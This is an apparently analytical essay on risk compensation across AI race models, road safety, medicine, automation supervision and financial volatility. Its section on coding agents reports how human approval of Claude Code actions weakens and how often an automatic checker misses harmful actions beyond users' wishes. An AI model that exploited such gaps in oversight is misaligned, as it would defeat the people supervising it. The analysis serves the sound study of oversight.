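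In the same model, if safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't respond, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. This offsets about a quarter of the gain, and for larger improvements Gan finds offsets of up to 34%. Under the common rule, the same improvement almost quadruples the research share, from 0.06% to 0.22%, though risk still falls slightly. The proportional increase is therefore much larger for labs that had nearly stopped than for labs that were already racing.

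### Races with too little safety but no compensation

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe.

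When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer with fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous with more.

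*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. A developer's performance is proportional to its performance spending raised to a power *b*. Its odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to its safety spending raised to a power *a*, divided by its performance raised to a power θ. When developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than *a*/*b*. For example, if *a* and *b* are both 0.5, θ is 1.5, and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its performance rises by 41% and its odds of avoiding disaster fall by 16%.

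Both models show that firms underinvest in safety. The changes they consider are new rivals and cheaper computing power, and neither result shows whether firms take more risk when safety improves. The models explain why a race may be too dangerous, but a new safety technique could still make it less dangerous.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online for a simple race. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more each round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

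The company in front at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied companies split the prize. A winner could then lose all its earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people and analyzed 338 in their main regressions, after excluding those who, for instance, failed a comprehension test or waited too long for a partner.

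Over nine rounds at a maximum of 90%, someone who always played Unsafe against a Safe opponent would win but keep only about 12 units on average, whereas two Safe players would get 59 each. Participants in this group still chose Unsafe often, and the researchers found no difference between them and the 60% group, though they had predicted one before collecting the data. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

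The researchers later added the 10% group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption reports the opposite, but the test statistics and the discussion agree on this direction.) Lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 60% led to no detectable compensation, while lowering it to 10% led to some. That compensation almost certainly offset only part of the reduction in risk, because cancelling a cut from 60% to 10% would have required players to choose Unsafe six times as often, and they were already choosing it frequently.

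The rival's behavior mattered more. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead reduced Unsafe play after a round in which both had played Safe, but the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis also included first-round choices, and then only barely (*p* = 0.048). Both findings come from exploratory analyses not planned in advance. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike the shared disasters in most race models.

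### When safety helps a firm compete

Competition can also push firms towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such accidents damage an agency's reputation or lead to fines, so a safer chatbot lowers the agency's costs and lets it take sales from its rivals. Because sales taken from a rival add little to the industry's total profit, each agency generally invests more in safety than would maximize that total.

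Tsoy does not study compensation, but a mild form of it occurs in the model because lower costs lead firms to sell more and use the AI more. Suppose each unit costs a firm 0.5 in total, including 0.1 for accidents, and better safety training halves the accident cost for every firm. If access fees stay the same, sales rise by 10%, so the total cost of accidents falls by 45% instead of 50%, which means the extra sales offset only 10% of the reduction.

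This result applies to common errors that harm the business using the AI. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, which would mostly harm others. Even for common errors, the provider may invest too little in safety, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of what a safer model is worth to the businesses that use it.

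## Whether protected people take more risk: roads, medicine and automation

Models of how AI developers behave produce offsets from about 10% to more than 200%, depending on their assumptions. Only measurement can settle how large offsets are in practice, and researchers have mostly measured them in people who drive, cycle, take medicines or supervise machines. The longest-running dispute is about car safety rules.

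### Car safety rules and seat belts

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government made several car safety features mandatory, including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). The economist Sam Peltzman modeled how road deaths varied with economic and other conditions to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules. He compared this estimate with the actual rate and found no benefit from the rules.

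Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that safety features led drivers to take more risks. In his theory, better-protected drivers drive faster to save time, which they can use to earn money. Fewer of them may die, but they crash more often and kill more pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. If he was right, the extra risk-taking offset about 100% of the safety benefit, and some of the danger moved to people who got little from the new features.

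Peltzman's result depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the standards, so any error in the estimate looks like a change in driving. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and cited evidence he had left out that the standards were saving lives. The model also failed to predict death rates from before the standards. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering gains seemed to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset.

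Peltzman later called the study "primitive" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also said his critics accept the basic theory and argue only about the size of the response.

Most studies in this dispute used totals for a country, state, county or city, which don't show how anyone drove. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) points out that nearly all earlier tests were indirect. In some, economists found smaller gains than engineers had expected. In others, pedestrians and motorcyclists fared worse when cars became safer. Both patterns fit risk compensation, but the first would also appear if the engineers had been too optimistic.

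Seat belts allow a better test because states and provinces required people to wear them at different times. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared US states before and after such laws. This helped them separate the effect of belts from that of careful driving, since careful people are more likely to wear them. Belt use reduced deaths, though by less than the federal government had estimated. They found no significant sign that drivers compensated by driving less carefully, which should have shown up as more deaths among people outside cars.

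A Canadian study compared driving in Newfoundland, which had begun to enforce a seat-belt law, with driving in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and hardly changed in Nova Scotia. Observers in both provinces recorded speeds, following distances, stopping at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders drove more slowly on expressways, the opposite of what risk compensation predicts. A 1994 experiment found that people drove faster and less carefully when belted, so the effect may exist in some drivers, but it seems too small to cancel much of the protection belts give.

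### Taxis, racing cars and bicycle helmets

Anti-lock brakes produced a much less encouraging result. In a trial in Munich, some of a company's taxis had them and others, otherwise identical, did not. Over three years, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed about as often as the rest, or slightly more. Either riskier driving cancelled out the brakes' benefit, or the brakes did little for safety in the first place. Observers who rode along as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately, so behavior probably explains at least part of the result.

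Anti-lock brakes also seem to change which crashes happen. According to a 2004 estimate, they reduced crashes between vehicles by 18% but led to 35% more crashes in which a car ran off the road. The results look better for motorcycles. In 2010, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found that models with anti-lock brakes had 37% fewer fatal crashes than models without. Some of that difference may be because careful riders are more likely to choose safer motorcycles.

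The largest offsets come from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* examines Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes, on average, left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit reported in 2007 that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, but that injuries still fell. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison found in 2010 that accidents increased after NASCAR required head and neck restraints in 2001.

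Bicycle helmets show how weak the effect can be outside racing. A 2019 systematic review by Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues found 23 studies of whether helmet use is associated with riskier cycling. Eighteen did not support this, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. In many of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely. Careful people may be more likely to wear helmets, which would hide some of the extra risk-taking in surveys, so experiments are more informative. In one experiment, regular helmet wearers cycled more slowly without their helmets, while people who rarely wore one rode at the same speed either way. Removing a familiar protection may therefore make people more careful, even if adding it doesn't lead anyone to ride recklessly.

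### Naloxone and HPV vaccination

Naloxone reverses opioid overdoses, and US states have made it easier for people without medical training to obtain and use. Some economists worry that it encourages drug use by making overdoses less likely to be fatal. In a 2018 working paper, Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared states that widened access at different times. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts after access widened, with no overall reduction in opioid deaths and a 14% increase in the Midwest.

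The extra emergency visits don't prove that anyone took more risks, because people who would have died may have survived and continued to use drugs. In another comparison of states, Daniel Rees and colleagues found in 2017 that naloxone laws were associated with 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths and no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Fentanyl, a very potent opioid, was spreading across the country at different speeds during the same years, which makes the effect of the laws hard to isolate. The size of the offset therefore remains disputed. Taken at face value, one study suggests a full offset and the Rees study suggests a partial one at most.

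The evidence on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV) is much clearer. HPV spreads through sex and can cause cancer, and some parents feared that the vaccine would encourage girls to have riskier sex. Anupam Jena, Dana Goldman and Seth Seabury used insurance records to compare 21,610 vaccinated girls and young women with 186,501 unvaccinated ones. The vaccinated group had more sexually transmitted infections after vaccination, which could look like risk compensation, but it had also had more before. Once the researchers allowed for that, vaccination made almost no difference (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.38), though they could not rule out a modest increase.

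### What makes an offset large

A large offset should be more likely when people notice the protection, gain from riskier behavior, and control the risk themselves. The cases can be compared on all three conditions.

| Case | Noticeable | Riskier behavior pays | Person controls the risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing drivers | Yes | Yes, it wins races | Largely | Partial to full |
| Munich taxis | Yes, when braking hard | Yes, it saves working time | Largely | About full, if the brakes help |
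| Seat belts | Yes | Slightly | Largely | None detected in most studies |
| Bicycle helmets | Yes | Slightly | Partly | None in most studies |
| Naloxone | If users know about it | Yes, for many users | Partly, as someone else must give it | Disputed |
| HPV vaccine | Hardly, in daily life | Possibly | Partly | None detected |

People can hardly respond to protection they don't know about. This also counts against Peltzman's result, since drivers can't feel that a steering column will collapse in a crash. But noticing protection isn't enough to make people take more risk, because belt and helmet wearers notice theirs every day. People can become much more careful when they notice more danger. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, motor insurance claims fell by 40%, then returned to normal over six weeks. Road deaths took about two years to return to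 their old level. Some of the fall may have come from lower speed limits during the switch, but drivers also had good reason to take care on suddenly unfamiliar roads.

Of the possible explanations, the payoff from taking risks fits the cases best. A racing driver who brakes later may win, and a taxi driver who hurries can carry more passengers, but most commuters gain only a few minutes. In a 1994 driving simulator experiment, raising the cost of accidents greatly reduced their number without changing how fast people drove. Higher speed limits and lower fines made people drive faster but did not increase accidents. People seem to adjust whichever behavior is penalized or rewarded, which may not be the behavior researchers are measuring.

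There is less evidence on the effect of control, because the protected person had at least some control in every case. Cyclists' safety depends partly on drivers, who may also respond to the helmet. In one English study, drivers left 8.5 centimeters less room when passing a cyclist in a helmet, though according to a later analysis the difference didn't matter because the gap was still wide enough. None of these studies changed only how much control people had.

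Six cases are too few to weight each condition, and anyone who rates the payoffs now already knows the studies' results. Still, an AI developer's position is closer to a racing driver's than a commuter's if it can see its failure rate fall, earns money from wider use and decides what to deploy.

### Watching over automation

A person who supervises an automated system can take more risk by paying less attention. The system may work so reliably that this seems harmless until the system fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, later defended the meta-analysis.

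The meta-analysis ranks systems by degree of automation. A system ranks higher if it does more of the work at a given stage of a task, or if it takes over later stages as well, from gathering information to analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, the researchers calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's performance, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical):

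| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore went with better routine work and worse recovery from failure. The drawbacks looked greatest when automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions, as AI agents do. Six experiments covered this change, but only two of them measured performance after a failure. In those two, the average correlation between the degree of automation and that performance was −0.90, which is weak evidence from so few experiments. With rankings alone, we also can't tell how much performance was lost or whether the routine gains were worth it.

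Most of the participants were students who had only recently learned the task. Jamieson and Skraaning noted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Air traffic controllers showed no effect of automation. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine conditions, but their experiment contributed no result on recovery from failure.

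In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power plant crews in a full simulator as the crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automated help. More automation improved their awareness of the situation, and the expected loss of performance after a failure did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues objected that the part that failed in the experiment was a valve in the plant, while the automation that helped the crews kept working. A system that helps people manage faults should help when a fault occurs. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the system itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. They also noted that the study had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and that the crews'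 own ratings suggested higher automation left them more out of the loop. They concluded that the question was still open for complex workplaces, which seems right. The student experiments may exaggerate the problem, but the nuclear study did not test a failure of the automation itself, which is the kind that matters most for someone who supervises an AI agent.

### Cars that partly drive themselves

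Partial driving automation steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and takes over when needed. Millions of people now supervise these systems with no professional training.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed three groups, 29 people in all, for four weeks as they drove cars with Pilot Assist, Volvo's system for steering and speed control. It reports that by the last two weeks, the odds of distraction or hands-free driving were higher with the system than in manual driving. In two of the groups, these odds rose as drivers got used to the system. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

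IIHS describes a second study, which followed 14 people who had never used such a system as they drove with Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The car reminds inattentive drivers to pay attention, then gives stronger warnings and finally slows down. Over the month, drivers learned to respond to reminders sooner, so fewer reminders escalated to stronger warnings. But drivers also looked away from the road more, spent more time on other activities and received more first reminders. A manufacturer that counted only the stronger warnings would have seen an improvement while attention got worse. The sample was very small, but this is the clearest example among these studies of measured risk falling as the hazard grows.

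More automation doesn't always have this effect. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers of a Volvo S90 were less likely to be disengaged while using cruise control alone than while driving manually. Drivers of a Range Rover Evoque used their phones more with cruise control, and their phone use increased as they got used to it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes earlier findings on attention and workload as mixed.

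Distraction matters most if it leads to crashes. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) compared Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation, using police-reported crashes from 17 states and estimates of miles driven. All the cars in the main comparison had simpler safety systems that brake in an emergency or help keep the car in its lane.

| Crashes with partial automation, compared with simpler systems alone | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
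|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 26% lower | 43% lower |
| Nissan, leaving the lane | 25% lower | 31% lower |

Nissans with partial automation had about a quarter fewer of these crashes on highways. But the difference was even larger on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system, so the system probably does not explain it. Buyers of the option may have driven more carefully or had better headlights. BMWs with partial automation had 11% fewer lane-departure crashes on highways, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that either system prevents crashes, but the data did not show how often drivers used them, and both were early designs.

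A zero effect on crashes could mean that distraction cancels a real safety gain, or that there is little gain to cancel. By contrast, Nissan's automatic emergency braking on its own was associated with 49% fewer rear-end crashes on highways. It brakes only when a crash is imminent, so drivers still do all the routine driving and have little reason to look away.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) investigated two 2024 crashes in which Ford cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. Neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered just before impact. Three people in the other vehicles died, while both Ford drivers had minor injuries. The board concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. Ford's monitoring system missed glances away from the road and could not distinguish a driver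 watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise.

Two crashes are too few to show how often this happens, and the federal government does not require the systems to record crash data. Their use is growing quickly, though. Autoblog's *Hands-Free Driving Is Surging* cites Ford's figure that BlueCruise mileage rose 88% in 2025.

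A car that needs no supervisor avoids this problem, though it may have others. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares crashes of highly automated vehicles with those of human drivers. Waymo's cars were involved in an estimated 64 crashes serious enough to report to police in about 50 million miles without a driver, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* describes this as a lower crash rate than that of human drivers. The risk from lost attention may therefore be greatest when automation works well enough for people to stop watching but still needs them to take over.

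### From approving an AI agent's actions to stopping them

Coding agents are now somewhere near that middle. They write and run software with varying amounts of human checking, and their logs record how people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could let the agent act without approval.

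| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

In the first row, new users have had fewer than 50 sessions, and in the second, around 10. Automatic approval passed 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic suggests that as users gain experience, they stop approving every step and instead let the agent work, stepping in when something goes wrong.

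The higher interruption rate supports this reading, but less than it seems to, because it is measured per turn and turns differ in length. A turn is everything the agent does between one prompt and the next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and one from an expert to about twelve. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differed by the same amount, interruptions would fall from about 1 per 100 actions for new users to 0.75 for experienced ones. Expertise at a task is different from experience with the tool, so this only illustrates how interruptions could rise per turn while falling per action.

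The users who reach 750 sessions may also have wanted more autonomy from the start. Approval was the default, so some of the change may just be people getting around to adjusting their settings.

Session outcomes offer better signs. In sessions that ran into trouble, experts reached success backed by evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up in 19% of these sessions, and everyone else in 5% to 7%. Experts, who delegated more per prompt, also recovered better, which is the reverse of what the lumberjack effect would suggest. But a model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. The outcomes also measure whether the task was finished, and an agent can finish a task while still causing harm, such as leaking a password.

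People also seem to pay much more attention to some decisions than others. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session, but only about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Most requests are probably harmless, so a low rejection rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. However, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, which means many people had already stopped supervising the agent this way.

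Anthropic responded with an automatic checker, described in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip the check. For other actions, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and the model then checks those cases more carefully. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to step in.

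Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Before the change, Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid professionals on a coding task. Once in each session, the vendor replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode's checker stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

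The decline looks like fatigue. It isn't risk compensation, because nobody had given the testers extra protection, but it shows that a human approval step can provide very little safety. For people who supervise like these testers, extra risk-taking is therefore unlikely to cancel out the safety gained from auto mode. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the checker let through 116, so at the same average harm per command, an agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many to cause as much harm. Among the business customers that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more code changes, far less than an eightfold increase. This comparison leaves out any rise in severity as agents work for hours on larger tasks.

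The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the study probably understates how careful people are when their own data is at stake. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm across all use. Anthropic also did not assign users to the two modes at random.

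Someone who carefully reads each request may be less safe after switching to auto mode. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, the checker missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. If a careful reviewer misses 5%, a checker that misses 17% would let through more than three times as many harmful actions. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure changes.

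Auto mode therefore probably improves supervision for the many users who were approving almost everything, and worsens it for the careful few unless they keep reviewing the most important actions themselves. It is still unclear how well people will catch the checker's mistakes once they rely on it, but the 1,053-person study suggests they may miss most of them. Testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker would have allowed, even though each command was on the screen waiting for their approval.

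## How low measured risk builds up danger in financial markets

When traders buy more because prices have been calm, their buying can keep prices calm, which encourages more buying. Their reaction can make the market look safer to everyone, unlike that of a driver who speeds up because a car feels safe. Economists use the term endogenous risk for danger that people create through their own reactions, including reactions to measured risk.

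The idea that low measured risk can cause harm is most developed in finance. The economist Hyman Minsky expressed it as "stability is destabilizing". The modern version is the volatility paradox, the finding that low volatility encourages borrowing that makes crises possible. Volatility is the typical size of price movements, usually measured as the standard deviation of returns.

### The value-at-risk loop

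Many banks limit their trading by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability, such as 1%. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, explain how such a limit can produce a boom and a crash even if every firm obeys it:

1. Prices move less for a while, so measured volatility falls.
2. Value at risk per dollar of assets falls too. Each firm may now hold a larger position, and it borrows to buy one.
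3. The buying raises prices, which adds to the firms' capital. With more capital they can absorb other investors' sales, so prices become calmer still.
4. A shock causes losses. Capital falls and volatility rises, so every firm has to shrink its position at the same time. The sales push prices down further and force more sales.

Suppose a firm has capital of 10 and must keep its one-day 99% value at risk no higher than that. If returns follow a normal distribution, prices fall by more than 2.33 times the daily volatility on only 1% of days. The firm may therefore hold a position of at most 10 / (2.33 × volatility).

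| | Volatility 2% | Volatility 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest position | 215 | 429 |
| Loss if prices fall 3% | 6.4 | 12.9 |
| Capital left after that loss | 3.6 | none |
| Forced sales if prices fall only 1% and volatility is then 2% | 44 | 302 |

The 3% fall bankrupts the firm only if it comes after a calm period. The last row shows why even a small shock can spread. After a 1% fall, the firm loses 4.3 on the larger position and has 5.7 of capital left. If measured volatility also returns to 2%, that capital supports a position of only 122, but the firm holds 425.

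Lower volatility is dangerous when it is only temporary. If prices really have become half as volatile, a 3% fall is much rarer than before, and the firm's chance of losing all its capital in a day is still the 1% that the limit allows. But if the true volatility is still 2%, a firm with a position of 429 has a 12% chance of losing all its capital in a day. Actual rules leave a larger margin than this example does. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital, set the requirement for market risk at three times value at risk.

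In the example, volatility simply changes. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012), in *Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk*, derive it from the firms' own trading. Their banks care only about expected profit, so any caution comes from the value-at-risk limit. The banks trade with long-term investors, whose changing demand is the only outside source of price movements. The result is

volatility = fundamental volatility × *x* × exp(−*x*) × Ei(*x*).

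Fundamental volatility is what the market would have without banks, *x* is the scaled size of the long-term investors relative to the banks' capital, and Ei is the exponential integral function. If *x* is 1, volatility is 30% below its fundamental level, because well-capitalized banks cushion the shocks. If the banks then lose two thirds of their capital, *x* rises to 3 and volatility is 48% above its fundamental level. Leverage (assets divided by capital) falls by more than half, because it is inversely proportional to volatility in the model. The banks' holdings of the risky asset therefore fall by 84%, proportionally more than their capital.

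Risk models tend to miss this because most of them treat volatility as independent of what traders do. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand think this assumption is harmless on perhaps 99.9% of trading days, but on the remaining days firms act in unison and past prices are a poor guide. They conclude that the usual models understate risk in calm periods and overstate it in crises.

Banks behave somewhat like the firms in the loop. In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin (2014) examined eight of the largest US banks and brokers, including Lehman Brothers. When the 2007–09 crisis began, the firms' value at risk per dollar of assets rose by more than five standard deviations. Their value at risk relative to their own capital changed much less, because they cut their borrowing. This is good evidence for the selling half of the loop but weaker for the buying half, since value at risk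 per dollar had stayed within a narrow band from 2001 to early 2007.

The 2012 paper's example of the buying half is Barclays. From 1992 to 2010, the British bank's assets grew and shrank almost pound for pound with its debt. Its risk-weighted assets, a measure of risk in which riskier assets count for more, barely changed even when the bank expanded greatly. This may be partly because it bought assets that really were safer. The US Office of Financial Research's *The Volatility Paradox* also reports that some institutional investors increased their leverage when volatility was near record lows, but it doesn't say by how much.

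### Why crises persist when outside shocks shrink

Calm can encourage borrowing even without a value-at-risk rule. Brunnermeier and Sannikov's *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* divides the economy into "experts", who stand for productive firms and the banks that finance them, and households, who lend to the experts. In the main example, experts produce output each year equal to 11% of the capital they hold, such as machinery, while households produce 7%. Experts can raise outside money only through risk-free debt, so any loss comes out of their own net worth. They are also less patient than households, so once they consider their net worth a sufficient buffer, they pay out further profits instead of saving them.

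After a run of losses, experts have to sell capital to households, who pay less because they can't use it as productively. The lower price reduces the net worth of all the experts, so they sell more. If each round of losses causes another that is a fraction φ as large, the total loss is 1/(1 − φ) times the original. With φ = 0.5, the total is twice the original loss.

One might expect crises to disappear as outside shocks get smaller. The model gives a different answer:

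| Size of outside shocks (annual volatility) | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' leverage in normal times | 2.1 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Peak volatility added by forced selling | 6.64% | 6.69% | 6.51% | 6.33% |
| Share of time households hold some capital | 14.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Share of time households hold over half | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Experts respond to smaller shocks by paying out more and keeping thinner buffers. A 1% loss on their assets cuts their net worth by about 2% when shocks are 10%, but by about 10% when shocks are 0.1%. At its peak, forced selling therefore adds nearly as much volatility as it does with larger shocks. That peak depends much less on the size of the shocks than on how badly households would use the capital if they bought it, because this determines how far its price could fall.

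Smaller shocks make the economy much safer in this example, which the name "paradox" can obscure. Time in crisis falls by 78%, and time in the deepest crises by 95%. But nearly all of the improvement comes before shocks have fallen to 1%, and cutting them by another factor of ten adds almost nothing.

Better risk sharing, by contrast, can make crises more frequent. Brunnermeier and Sannikov add to their model accidents that destroy one expert's capital at a time. When an expert defaults, the lenders have to pay to check that the capital is gone, and they charge for this in advance, which discourages borrowing. In one version with outside shocks of 1%, the charge keeps experts' normal leverage at 1.4. If experts can insure one another against the accidents, the charge disappears and leverage rises to 6.4.

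The insurance removes a real waste, so each expert has good reason to buy it. However, it can't protect experts from a shock that hits all of them, and they face such a shock with thinner buffers. Brunnermeier and Sannikov use this to explain how securitization, in which banks sell on the risk of their loans, could make each bank safer but the whole system less stable. They add that such innovations would always be beneficial if regulators kept buffers adequate.

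Forced selling also makes unrelated assets fall together. Suppose two assets share the outside risk of 10%, and each has a further 10% risk of its own. Their correlation is 0.50 in normal times, but it rises to 0.73 at the peak of a crisis, when the shared risk reaches 16.6%. A firm that relied on figures from calm years to diversify would have less protection than it thought.

Mendo (2020), in *Risky low-volatility environments and the stability paradox*, distinguishes ordinary ups and downs from panics, in which lenders all lose confidence in banks at once. When outside shocks shrink, banks borrow more. Ordinary ups and downs still get smaller or at worst stay the same, but the economy becomes more exposed to panics. A panic can bankrupt the banks only if selling their assets at fire-sale prices wouldn't cover their debts. Calm increases those debts, and it also raises the current price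 of the assets, which then has further to fall.

In Mendo's model, exposure to panics has no effect on asset prices, and banks choose investments based on ordinary fluctuations. Someone who judged safety by price movements would see an improvement while the danger of collapse grew. The model is the clearest theoretical case of risk moving from where people measure it to where they don't, but the result depends on panics arriving at random and banks being unable to pass all their investment risk to others.

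### Low volatility and later banking crises

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested the paradox on data covering 60 countries and 259 banking crises, with records for Britain and the United States going back to 1800. They measured how far each country's stock market volatility deviated from its long-run trend, using only information available at the time, and averaged the deviations over the previous five years. They also controlled for national income, inflation, public debt and the quality of political institutions.

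With these other factors included, the level of volatility did not predict crises, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. A 1% fall in volatility below its trend was associated with a 1.01% increase in the probability that a crisis would begin. If that means percentage points, as is usual for this kind of estimate, the effect is large, because a typical OECD country has a banking crisis only about once in 37 years, a probability of about 2.7% a year.

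The estimate was 0.64% based on only the previous year's volatility and 0.84% based on ten years. A peak at around five years makes sense if people need several calm years to change their behavior and eventually come to see calm as normal. Low volatility alone was a moderately good warning sign. Given a year in which a crisis began and a year in which none did, using it to pick the riskier one would identify the crisis year 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

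More recent data also fit the proposed mechanism. When volatility was 1% below trend, excess credit later rose by 0.73% (across 37 countries since the 1960s) and banks' excess leverage rose by 0.63% (across 31 countries since the 1980s).

The link between calm markets and later crises did not appear before the First World War, when stock markets mattered less and most banks were partnerships. It was also missing in 24 OECD countries between 1967 and 2006, using either of two lists of crises, though that sample contains few crises. Calm markets and later crises could also have a common cause, such as optimism about the economy. The link remained when the researchers controlled for interest rates and credit growth, but optimism is harder to measure. The results also don't show whether the calm did more harm than good overall.

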